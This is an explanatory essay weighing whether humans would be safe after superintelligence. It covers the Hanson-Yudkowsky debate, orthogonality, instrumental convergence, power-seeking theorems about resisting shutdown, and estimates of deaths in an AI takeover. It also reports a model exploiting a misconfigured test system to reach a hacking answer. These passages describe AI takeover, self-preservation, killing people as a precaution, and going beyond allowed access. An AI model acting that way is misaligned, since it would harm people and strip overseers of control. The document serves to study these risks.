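# Whether a World After Superintelligence Would Be Safe for Humans

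## What the question asks and what "safe" can mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people and take over the work of improving machines, after which change is too fast for people to follow or predict. Much of the writing on the subject is about whether and when this will happen. How humans would fare afterwards is a separate question, and even someone who doubts the event can consider it. If AI systems far more capable than people did most of the work and made most of the decisions, who would still be alive, what would they live on, and would they have any say? Writers who answer "safe" or "not safe" often have different outcomes in mind, so the word needs to be defined before their arguments can be assessed.

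### Where the idea came from

The core argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

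Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, complained in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had not followed up what happens if that proviso fails. Vinge applied the word "singularity" to Good's intelligence explosion. (John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, apparently about ordinary technical progress.) Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology.

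Vinge did not think people could keep a superintelligent mind as a tool, any more than rabbits keep people as tools. He argued that locking it up would fail because a fast enough mind would find "helpful advice" that set it free. Building in strict rules would also fail, because they would make it less able than a machine without them, and human competition would favour the more dangerous machine. He still left the outcome open, and considered both human extinction and a world "filled with benevolent gods" possible.

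In late 2008 two bloggers developed these hints into rival pictures of the future. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains the whole exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected one AI to become able to keep improving itself, and then to become enormously more capable within a week or perhaps two years, a jump the debaters called "foom". In what he called the default case, researchers with shallow insight build the system, its goals drift while it rewrites itself, and the goals stop changing once it is clever enough to protect them. One mind then controls the future, with goals that nobody chose. On this view, the outcome depends entirely on getting those goals right beforehand, which Yudkowsky thought extremely hard.

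Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took Yudkowsky to mean a rise of some twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, and found that growth rate unbelievable. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right. He imagined some years of work to reach the critical point, then a rise of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had advanced nanotechnology, and a further rise after that.

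Hanson also cited the case of Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group with a head start could pull far ahead of everyone else, this one looked well placed to do it, but it lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones, so he expected AI to spread through a competitive economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes Hanson's view as gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolutions. Yudkowsky thought the origin of life and the origin of human minds were better precedents. Three or four precedents can't settle which comparison is right, and people still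 disagree along much the same lines.

By the autumn of 2026 the subject had reached general magazines and the US Congress. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay TIME published in October, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. On 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). The same day, a member of Congress called for a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

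### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a population of them, that greatly outperforms even the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, from chemistry to tax law. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. The American government now uses the term differently. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order of September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", with no change of meaning for now. An official document about super intelligence may therefore concern ordinary software.

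Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes days to months. For example, a laboratory's system might match the laboratory's engineers in March and outperform every research institute on Earth by May. Takeoff is slow if it takes years to decades, as the spread of steam power did. Authors use these terms differently. Yudkowsky's two-year case is slow by this definition, though he thought it left his argument intact.

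A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers, or the people it affects, do not want. For example, an AI told to raise a company's reported profits might falsify the accounts. An indifferent AI has goals that give no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans. An AI that wanted only to calculate more digits of pi would flood an inhabited valley if it needed the hydroelectric power, even though it had no hostility toward the people living there. Misalignment is the broader idea, because it also includes an AI that cares a good deal about people but drugs the water supply to keep everyone calm.

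A single dominant AI, which the literature calls a singleton, is one AI or one tightly coordinated group that no rival can stop. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. In a plural world, usually called "multipolar", there are several superintelligences and none can overrule the rest. For example, there might be an American one, a Chinese one and a few that belong to companies, each able to hurt the others but not to give them orders. The distinction depends on the number of independent parties, so a million copies of one AI that act on a common plan are a single dominant AI if nobody else can stop them.

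The post-singularity regime is whatever lasting arrangement of power, property and law follows the arrival of superintelligence. The word "lasting" matters because people could live well for thirty years under an arrangement that then collapses.

### Safe as a scale

The possible outcomes for humans run roughly from worst to best as follows.

| Outcome | Who is alive | What they live on | Who decides the future |
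|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody | Nothing | AIs |
| Survival of a few | A remnant, perhaps on a reserve | Whatever AIs leave or allot | AIs |
| Comfort without power | Most people | Gifts that AIs could withdraw | AIs |
| A secure share of wealth | Most people | Property or income that AIs have a standing reason to respect | Mostly AIs |
| Continued human control | Most people | Their own wealth and the work of AIs | Humans |

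Comfort and a secure share can look the same from day to day. A well-kept pet and a pensioner may eat equally well, but only the pensioner has a claim to the next meal. Both outcomes involve disempowerment, meaning that humans lose the ability to steer their own future, whether or not they survive and prosper.

Parts of the ordering are debatable. Vinge thought physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility, given how people treat animals. "Human control" also doesn't specify which humans are in control. Vinge repeated the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might decide they no longer need citizens. If a dozen people commanded obedient superintelligences, their own situation would fit the last row of the table, while everyone else's could fit any of the other rows.

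Much of the public argument is about the top row. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) reports its researchers' view that smarter-than-human AI, if developed this decade, would bring "an unprecedented catastrophe", and quotes a widely endorsed statement about the risk of extinction. Wang's objection to a handover concerns the bottom row, and he could still hold it even if he were sure that everyone would survive in luxury.

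Hanson's own forecast falls in between. He expected minds like ours to move into computers as "ems", software copies of particular human brains, and later to give way to other kinds of AI. Some of today's people might live on as "ancients" at the margins of that world. They would receive a tiny fraction of its income, which would be "plenty for survival among such vast wealth". The new population would protect this share through limited property rights, which it would enforce to keep peace among its own members.

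If that forecast is right in every detail, someone whose test is survival would call the result safe, and so would someone who asks only for a secure income. Wang's test is whether humans keep their agency, and the ancients have almost none, so the same world fails it. All three could agree on every fact about who owns what and who lives how long, so further evidence about AI would not resolve their disagreement.

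In 2008, Yudkowsky had factual doubts about Hanson's picture, but he first asked a question that didn't depend on them: what would be good about such a future if almost nobody in it valued the things people value now? If the answer was nothing, he wrote, preventing that future was worth almost any risk. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it. He gave the example of ems who are only mildly upset at dying because other recent copies of them live on, and said this didn't seem terrible to him. Yudkowsky's standard goes beyond the table because it concerns what the whole future contains as well as how humans fare, so a person could accept that the ancients are safe and still think the future a waste.

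### What the arguments turn on

Whether a world after superintelligence would be safe for humans depends mostly on how large the power gap between AIs and humans is, how many AIs there are, what their goals are, and how quickly they arrive.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of power gap. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs very fast. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, so that one of their days would give him about 2,700 years to plan. Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind. Vinge suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed might live through a thousand years without reaching any human insight, and that people might compare to a strong superintelligence as the dog compares to them. The size of the gap determines whether ordinary social science still applies. Hanson said that, to a first approximation, economists can't tell whether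 the agents in their models are AIs or humans, and he counted this in the models' favour. Yudkowsky thought this was the mistake, because the models treat AIs as cheaper, more numerous people, when an AI could expand and redesign its own mind.

The number of AIs matters because rivals can check one another, though it is less clear that this would help humans. Yudkowsky also feared a world of many AIs, because he thought they could easily coordinate to "cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems".

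The AIs' values matter most when nothing else restrains them. Yudkowsky insisted that superior power is not itself unfriendly, since a mind stronger than any other could still choose not to kill people or order them around. Hanson answered that many people would treat the attempt to build such a mind as an act of war, even if its makers meant it to be kind. He also thought the field worried too much about values, and in *Chalmers Reply #2* on Overcoming Bias he put more trust in strictly enforcing contracts.

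The speed of a takeoff affects how much time people have to respond. Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unprecedented. Speed also affects the number of AIs, because a longer takeoff gives competitors more time to copy the leader. Hanson thought such leaks explained why farming and industry had spread to many groups while our form of life seems to have wiped out every other.

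Yudkowsky's default case combines a huge capability gap, one AI, unwanted goals and a fast takeoff. Hanson's forecast takes nearly the opposite position on the number of AIs and the speed of takeoff. These four features can also occur in other combinations. A slow takeoff could still end with one winner, in which case an argument for safety that relies on rivalry between AIs may fail. An argument that relies on kindness fails if there are ten rival superintelligences and all of them are indifferent to people, which is also possible.

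### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody can observe a world after superintelligence in advance, so all the evidence is indirect. Theoretical arguments and models show what follows from stated assumptions, for example that trade benefits both sides if neither can take what the other has, but they can't show that the assumptions will hold. Historical cases show how people with a large advantage have treated people without one, and which protections lasted. But both sides in those cases were human, and the stronger side often needed the weaker side's labour, so these cases may make a world after superintelligence look safer than it would be.

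Tests and incidents involving today's AI systems can refute a claim that no AI would ever do a certain thing. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that a much more capable system would be safe, because that system might recognise the test or behave differently once nobody could correct it. Surveys and forecasts show what informed people believe and how widely they disagree, but they add little independent evidence about the outcome, because respondents are mostly weighing the same arguments. An average can also hide that one respondent was thinking of extinction and another of lost control.

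## The argument that an indifferent superintelligence would destroy what humans need

In Yudkowsky's default case, one AI ends up in charge of the future with goals that nobody chose. The usual argument that such an AI would harm people, even if it were only indifferent to them, has four premises:

1. Intelligence does not fix goals. A superintelligence could pursue almost any aim, including one that gives humans no weight.
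2. Most aims are easier to achieve with more resources and with fewer agents who might interfere.
3. Humans live on land, energy and materials that the AI could use, and they might try to switch it off or build a rival.
4. A superintelligence would be able to take those resources and prevent that interference.

If all four are true, an indifferent superintelligence would harm humans. Some of the harm would be a side effect. For example, an AI might cover the world's farmland with machinery, and people would starve even though the AI wasn't trying to harm them. Other harm would be a deliberate precaution, in which the AI disables or kills people because some of them might build a second superintelligence with different goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that humans might be threats to such an AI but are certainly physical resources.

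### Intelligence without good goals

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant mind and a dull one could both, in principle, have nearly any final goal. He noted a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis still allows for a superintelligence that cares only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

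Bostrom argues that intelligence need not make an agent act morally, in answer to the objection that a mind clever enough to run the world would also realise that killing people is wrong. He draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom's answer doesn't depend on Hume being right, because an agent could have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or could plan superbly while lacking some faculty that moral understanding requires. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who never cares about pain that will fall on a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. People may call him irrational, but he could still be brilliant at getting what he wants.

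This answers the objection but shows only what is possible. Bostrom accepted that people might deliberately build a superintelligence that values human welfare, although he thought one that only calculates pi would probably be easier to build. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes that an AI trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want something random. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad points out that existing AI systems already reproduce many human moral judgments, so nobody can assume that a superintelligence would fail to see what is wrong with disempowering humanity. It might see this and not care, but he thinks that also needs an argument.

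### Why most goals favour gathering resources

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. Bostrom developed a similar idea, which he called instrumental convergence. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent continues to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own life. It has a reason to keep its present goal, because a later version of itself with a different goal would stop pursuing the present one. It also has reasons to become more intelligent, improve its technology and gather resources.

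Gathering resources is the most dangerous of these for humans. Even an AI with a small goal might not stop early. Bostrom discussed an AI whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can spend more resources checking the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI continues as long as nothing else it could do is worth more. Similarly, an AI whose goals concerned only its home planet could use material from other stars to build defences for it. Expansion would also take few resources for an AI with mature technology, since one successful probe that copies itself could start settling a large part of the observable universe.

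Bostrom qualified this argument. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises. He also thought that strategic interaction between several agents of similar power complicates the argument in ways that nobody fully understood, so his clearest examples concern a single dominant AI. He warned against trusting an AI that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal. An AI whose goal was to compute digits of pi, for example, would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to produce more digits by destroying humanity than by working with it.

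### What $77 has to do with sunlight

A common reply is that space is huge, so superintelligences could take what they want and leave Earth alone. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky responds by calculating the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. At Earth's distance D, sunlight is spread over a sphere of area 4πD², and Earth, with radius R, catches the light falling on a disc of area πR². Its share is therefore R²/(4D²). With R at 6.4 million metres and D at 150 billion metres, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than half a billionth.

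Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The same share of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's fortune, when it was about $170 billion, was $77.18. So for an AI that captured the rest of the Sun's output, leaving Earth its sunlight would be like Arnault giving away $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault does not send someone $77 merely because he can afford to. Even if Arnault spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion payments, and there are many more possible ways to spend $77 than that.

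The comparison shows that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare Earth just because it would lose almost nothing by doing so. If an AI gets nothing it values from the gap in its collectors, it does slightly better without the gap. But the comparison doesn't show that the AI would have no reason to leave one. Yudkowsky calls the analogy narrow and says he isn't claiming that Arnault has never done any good. If Arnault wanted to help, $77 would be no obstacle, and an AI with even slight concern for people might likewise give up the sunlight. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, acknowledges in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses are still around after losing most of their economic use because some humans like them. Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that people could trade for the sunlight, since a superintelligence could probably make more with it than people could offer in return.

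An AI with the goal of keeping people alive could do so with the resources of one planet. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies use about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The real requirement is higher because growing food wastes a lot of energy, but one planet could still meet it.

The argument also assumes that some AI will want nearly all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky's simplest reason is that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call that a failure and build another. He also thinks companies will keep training AIs to solve harder problems, and that this training produces systems that don't give up. His example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1. In a test of hacking skill, the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start. The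 model found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to start a new copy of that computer, and had the copy print the answer. Yudkowsky adds that an AI content with "enough" might still build a more ambitious successor to do its work.

He compares this persistence to that of the chess engine Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without emotion. But Stockfish has never tried to acquire more computers to win more reliably, because its search covers only chess moves. The example supports the claim that companies will build tenacious systems, but it gives much less support to the claim that those systems will have goals with no natural stopping point.

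### How Earth would lose its light

The collectors Yudkowsky has in mind would form a Dyson swarm, a huge number of mirrors or panels that orbit a star and capture most of its light. An AI that wanted that much energy would have to go into space for it, because the Sun's total output is about two billion times what reaches Earth. But an indifferent AI could do serious damage by running its industry on the ground before it had put anything in orbit. Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it away, and if energy use on the planet rose about a hundredfold, waste heat alone would warm it by about 0.7°C.

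In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how fast machines could surround the Sun with mirrors. In their design, the machines take Mercury apart for material and place the mirrors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, where each batch powers the next round of mining. The job takes about 31 years, but most of the material moves in the last four. If the builders left no gap for Earth's sunlight, it would hardly change for 27 years, and people could live through that time without learning whether the builders meant to spare them. The light would drop by a few percent in the 28th year and almost all be gone by the end. Photosynthesis would stop and the planet's surface would freeze within months.

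How much sunlight an AI would give up by sparing humans depends on the engineering. Yudkowsky's figure is for a gap that follows Earth around the Sun and lets through only the light that would hit it, so collectors would have to steer out of the way. A permanent empty ring in the plane of Earth's orbit would be simpler, but it would take up about one part in 25,000 of the swarm. Both figures treat the Sun as a point. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth, so for people to see all of it through a gap at Mercury's distance, a moving gap would need to take up about one part in 70,000 of the swarm, and a permanent ring about 0.7%. On Arnault's scale, that ring would be equivalent to more than $1 billion, although a second layer of collectors further out could recover most of the light that missed Earth. Broken collectors would also drift into the gap unless something kept removing them,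 so sparing Earth would take continuing effort, which an AI could later stop making.

Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would not help if an AI used up the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun*, a forum essay, argues that a computer's maximum speed grows with its energy, most of which is locked up in its mass, and that the Sun contains nearly all the mass within four light-years. The essay therefore predicts that advanced AI will turn at least half of the Sun into machines and fuel, probably within 10,000 years, though this would require technology that nobody has. Competing AIs would do it to keep up with each other. A coordinated group might be more reluctant to take steps that are hard to undo, but the essay predicts that it would still go ahead, since it could convert the machines into something else later.

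### The power-seeking theorems

Several researchers have tried to prove that AIs with many different goals would seek power. Thorstad describes an early attempt from 2015 by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Their model divides the universe into regions, and an AI tries to maximise the total value it assigns to them. It can invest resources in a region and sometimes get back more than it put in. If the AI is indifferent to what happens in one region, and could use extra resources from there to do better elsewhere, then every best strategy takes resources from that region. If the AI does care about the region, but only by at most some amount c, the same holds whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

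Thorstad finds this unsurprising. He writes that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He objects that a general argument about power-seeking should cover AIs that do care about humanity. But the theorem does support the argument for an indifferent AI, because it implies that such an AI would leave people alone only if it would lose more than it gained by taking their resources.

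He also objects that the designers could simply give the human region a high value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had a partial answer. In their example, an AI that values the region highly still rearranges it to suit its own preferences. Whether that is good for the people there depends on how closely the AI's preferences match theirs.

The best-known results, which Thorstad also discusses, come from Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. Their model has possible states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state, with later rewards counting for less. They measure the power of a state roughly as the best total reward an agent could get from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. To determine what "most" goals favour, they take a reward function and consider the different ways of reassigning its rewards among the states.

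For example, suppose an agent can be off, or can stay on and then choose state A or state B, where it will remain. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. In four of the six, the best state is A or B, so the agent does best by staying on. If staying on gave the agent 99 states to choose from, being off would be best in only 1% of the assignments. This is why the theorem suggests that many agents would resist being shut down. The theorem is based on counting the available options and doesn't account for what the designers wanted or how training works.

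Thorstad thinks there is a large gap between showing that agents tend to keep their options open and showing that they would cause a human catastrophe. An agent that prefers to keep its options open may not want power over people, and one that wants some power may not be willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things as well. The theorems also give equal weight to all possible reward functions, whereas designers choose what to reward. Their choices could still go wrong, but he thinks this needs a separate argument, which the theorems don't provide.

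### What follows from random goals

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what it would then probably do. In his model, the AI assigns a number D(W) to each complete way the world could go, W. It picks the act A with the highest expected value, ΣD(W)·P(W), where P(W) is the probability of W if the AI does A. Since the numbers are random, any two acts are equally likely to have the higher expected value, even if one is "gather resources" and the other is "don't".

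Some biases appear when there are more than two options or several decisions in a row. The AI is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results. It is often more likely to keep its desires than change them, which agrees with Bostrom. It also tends to choose acts that could lead to more choices later. If ten prizes are offered one at a time and the AI can take only one, the first prize has a one-in-ten chance of being its favourite, so it will probably wait.

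Gallow finds no general bias toward survival or toward gathering resources. He imagines a game in which an AI can either stay safely alive, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. A bias he does find, toward options that offer further choices, would lead it to play. He also describes an AI that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to accumulate resources would delay the milk. He concludes that the biases he finds give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

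Gallow and Turner reach different results partly because they describe goals differently. In Turner's model, a state is worth the same however the agent reached it. Gallow's AI can also care how it gets there, so an AI that loves calculating pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to use people's atoms for something else. He also assumes that knowing how much the AI likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes another. That seems wrong for the goals people usually worry about. An AI that wants paperclips will like nearly every world with more paperclips, and more resources usually mean more paperclips. Training AIs to get results, such as profits or cures, could well produce goals of this kind. Gallow's theorem is still a good reason not to infer resource-seeking from complete ignorance about an AI's goals, and he calls for empirical work on what AIs will want.

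Other philosophers have questioned particular steps. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue it. If they are right, an AI's goals may be less stable than Bostrom thought, though the new goals could be just as indifferent to people. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support his conclusion. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AIs might want power without wanting it strongly enough to seek human extinction. They compare AIs to states, which seek power but don't always destroy their competitors, perhaps because states give some weight to people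 in other countries.

### The recent case for ruthless AI

The most pessimistic writers don't base their arguments on AI having random goals. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so a system can end up with goals that nobody asked for. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who places himself in the same camp, made a separate argument in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence).

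Byrnes reasons that an AI acting at random would never found a successful company or invent a new science, so something has to explain how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI does what it predicts a skilled human would do. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI wants certain results and searches for actions that produce them. Such a search uses any method that works unless something rules it out. An AI that wants a person to be happy might drug them, and one taught that lying is bad might only learn to avoid getting caught.

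Byrnes thinks today's large language models get most of their ability from imitation, which is why they don't act like sociopaths. But he doesn't think imitation can take an AI far beyond what humans already know, so superintelligence would need consequentialism, either in a modified language model or in a new kind of system. Humans are consequentialists too, but evolution gave them social instincts that make most of them less ruthless, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to give an AI similar instincts.

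In the best reply, a commenter under the essay argued that a language model might become more goal-directed while keeping the human-like goals it had learned from people. If it could learn by imitation how humans invent things, it might also learn the social instincts that restrain people. Byrnes answered by imagining millions of language models in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make real discoveries, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks they would have to choose based on what works, and that over the centuries this selection would dilute what they had learned from humans.

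The commenter also pointed out that trial and error makes up a growing share of these models' training. This weakens Byrnes's claim that their abilities come mostly from imitation, but it also brings the models closer to the kind of system he fears. Byrnes gives good reasons to expect superintelligences that are very good at getting results. His argument that they would lose human-like restraint is more speculative, and nobody has run anything like the sealed box.

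### What the argument has to assume

For side-effect harm on the scale of extinction, all of the following would have to be true:

- At least one superintelligence has goals that more resources keep serving, with no early stopping point.
- Those goals give humans no weight, or less weight than the AI would gain by using what they need.
- Taking those resources is worth more to the AI than it costs, including any benefit it would lose by harming people.
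- No human institution or rival AI can stop it.
- It takes enough that people cannot survive on what is left.

The second assumption is the most disputed, and neither the orthogonality thesis nor the theorems establish it. If the last assumption fails, some people might survive in a much poorer world.

Even an AI with modest aims that needed few resources might harm humans as a precaution, to keep them from interfering. But it would have reason to kill them only if they remained a real threat and killing them worked better for the AI than watching them or taking away their advanced computers. The danger would probably be greatest early on, while people could still shut the AI down or build a competitor. The precautionary argument supports permanent disempowerment more strongly than extinction, because an AI could remove the threat and still leave people their farms, unless it also had a use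 for the land.

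## Reasons a superintelligence might spare humans it does not need

The argument that an indifferent superintelligence would kill people depends on its caring less about them than about what it would gain by taking the resources they need. It would have to care about people a great deal to give up a tenth of everything it could ever own for them, but a very faint reason might be enough for it to give up a billionth, even if people were of no use to it. It might be slightly fond of them, work out that killing them is wrong, or suspect that someone stronger would object.

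### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could spare humans if it cared about them even slightly. He guessed that killing them would gain it between a trillionth and a billionth of its eventual resources. Most of that gain would come from saving time, and little from the sunlight Earth intercepts. An AI that built up its industry as fast as possible would ruin the climate and kill many people incidentally. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

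A month's delay matters to an AI that aims to reach distant galaxies because the expansion of the universe carries them permanently out of reach. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of what an AI could reach. A month would then lose one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range. Expanding alien civilisations would increase the loss by claiming territory in the meantime. Matolcsi thinks the nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away, so a year's delay would still lose at most one part in 100 million.

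People give up more than a trillionth of their resources for things they hardly care about. Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and notes that most societies would spend much more than that to protect the environment or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and thinks it could easily end up with some faint attitude toward the civilisation that built it. He finds a 50% chance that it would care a little plausible, but thinks 10% is too low. However, an AI with a faint preference for humans to be dead would also lose almost nothing by acting on it.

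A billionth of the reachable universe is still several galaxies, so a lot depends on whether the AI measures its losses as a share of the universe or as a number of stars. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 Redwood Research post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. The commenter thought such an AI would accept some delay to avoid killing anyone. But it would lose only as many points by killing all eight billion people as by giving up eight million stars. On Ord's figure, a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, or about 25 billion stars if a galaxy has 100 billion, so this AI would kill everyone rather than wait a month. To accept the delay, it would have to value each person as much as about three stars, which few people would call a tiny preference.

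An AI with diminishing returns to resources would gain almost nothing from one more galaxy, so it could give up several for the sake of a mild preference for sparing humans. The small-care argument therefore works well for an AI that sets aside a share of its resources for minor concerns, as people do in Christiano's examples, but badly for one that values every star equally and people only slightly.

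### What a slight preference might be for

In reply to Christiano, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he doubts that actual humans would benefit. He compares such an AI to people who decide to preserve nature, but also end the suffering of wild animals and adjust the rest to their taste. An AI that treated humanity this way might replace people with an improved imitation of them, which Soares counts as killing us. He thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of making it want what people want.

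The commenter who imagined the star-counting AI gave a cruder example. An AI might acquire a goal connected with human approval, take over, and then run crude simulations of humans that praise its work all day. While the AI was weak, helping real people might have been the best way to get praise. Once it could simulate humans to praise it, it would have no further use for real ones.

The seriousness of this problem depends on how demanding the preference is. A preference for leaving people alone is much easier to specify than one for giving them the best possible lives, and an AI that got the latter slightly wrong could do something horrible. Another commenter under Soares's essay suggested that an AI might pick up from human culture a general respect for the boundaries of any creature that matters morally. Such an AI wouldn't create humans if there were none, but it would avoid violating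 the boundaries of those already here, and would do the same for a planet of octopus people. Soares's imitation scenario, by contrast, depends on an AI wanting to improve what it finds. Nobody knows which of these kinds of AI training would produce.

The ways to keep people alive that use the fewest resources are not the ones most people would choose. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boiled would take less, and scanning their brains and running them as software might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared about people only enough to do the last of these would not preserve Earth's environment.

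### How many people would die in a takeover

Greenblatt tries to quantify these considerations. He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, and he counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains without consent in a way that makes them someone very different. He starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because they prefer it or because someone else would reward them for it.

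He then gives a chance of about 20% that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, or it might be in an industrial race with other AIs. It might also just never get around to it, since human organisations are bad at tiny, cheap tasks that have nothing to do with their main work. This leaves about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and suffices. He makes small adjustments for AIs that care a good deal more, or that don't want to expand quickly, and arrives at these estimates:

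| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Average share of people killed | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 8% | No figure | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | No figure | 25% | 5% |
| All causes | No figure | 50% | 25% |

The 50% in the last row combines a 25% chance that everyone dies with a 75% chance that about 35% of people do. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and the result depends heavily on his first number, 85%. The commenter with the star-counting AI put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10–15%, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 12% and keep his next step the same, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough falls from about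 70% to about 10%.

### Before the AI is secure

The argument that an AI could spare people at little sacrifice assumes that it has already taken over. Suppose that killing a billion people would raise its chance of taking over from 90% to 91%. An extra 1% chance of controlling everything is worth ten million times as much as a billionth of everything, so an AI willing to give up only that billionth to spare people would still kill them. Greenblatt therefore expects that an AI caring slightly about people would prevent few of the deaths during the takeover itself. He thinks weaker AIs would probably kill more people than stronger ones, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning any other way. An AI might also spare some people to keep them as allies for a while.

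Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. Expanding a few days faster would barely change the AIs' total resources, but one AI that got a few days ahead of its rivals could end up with a much larger share, and it might wreck Earth to get that head start. Soares doesn't expect long fights of this kind, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead.

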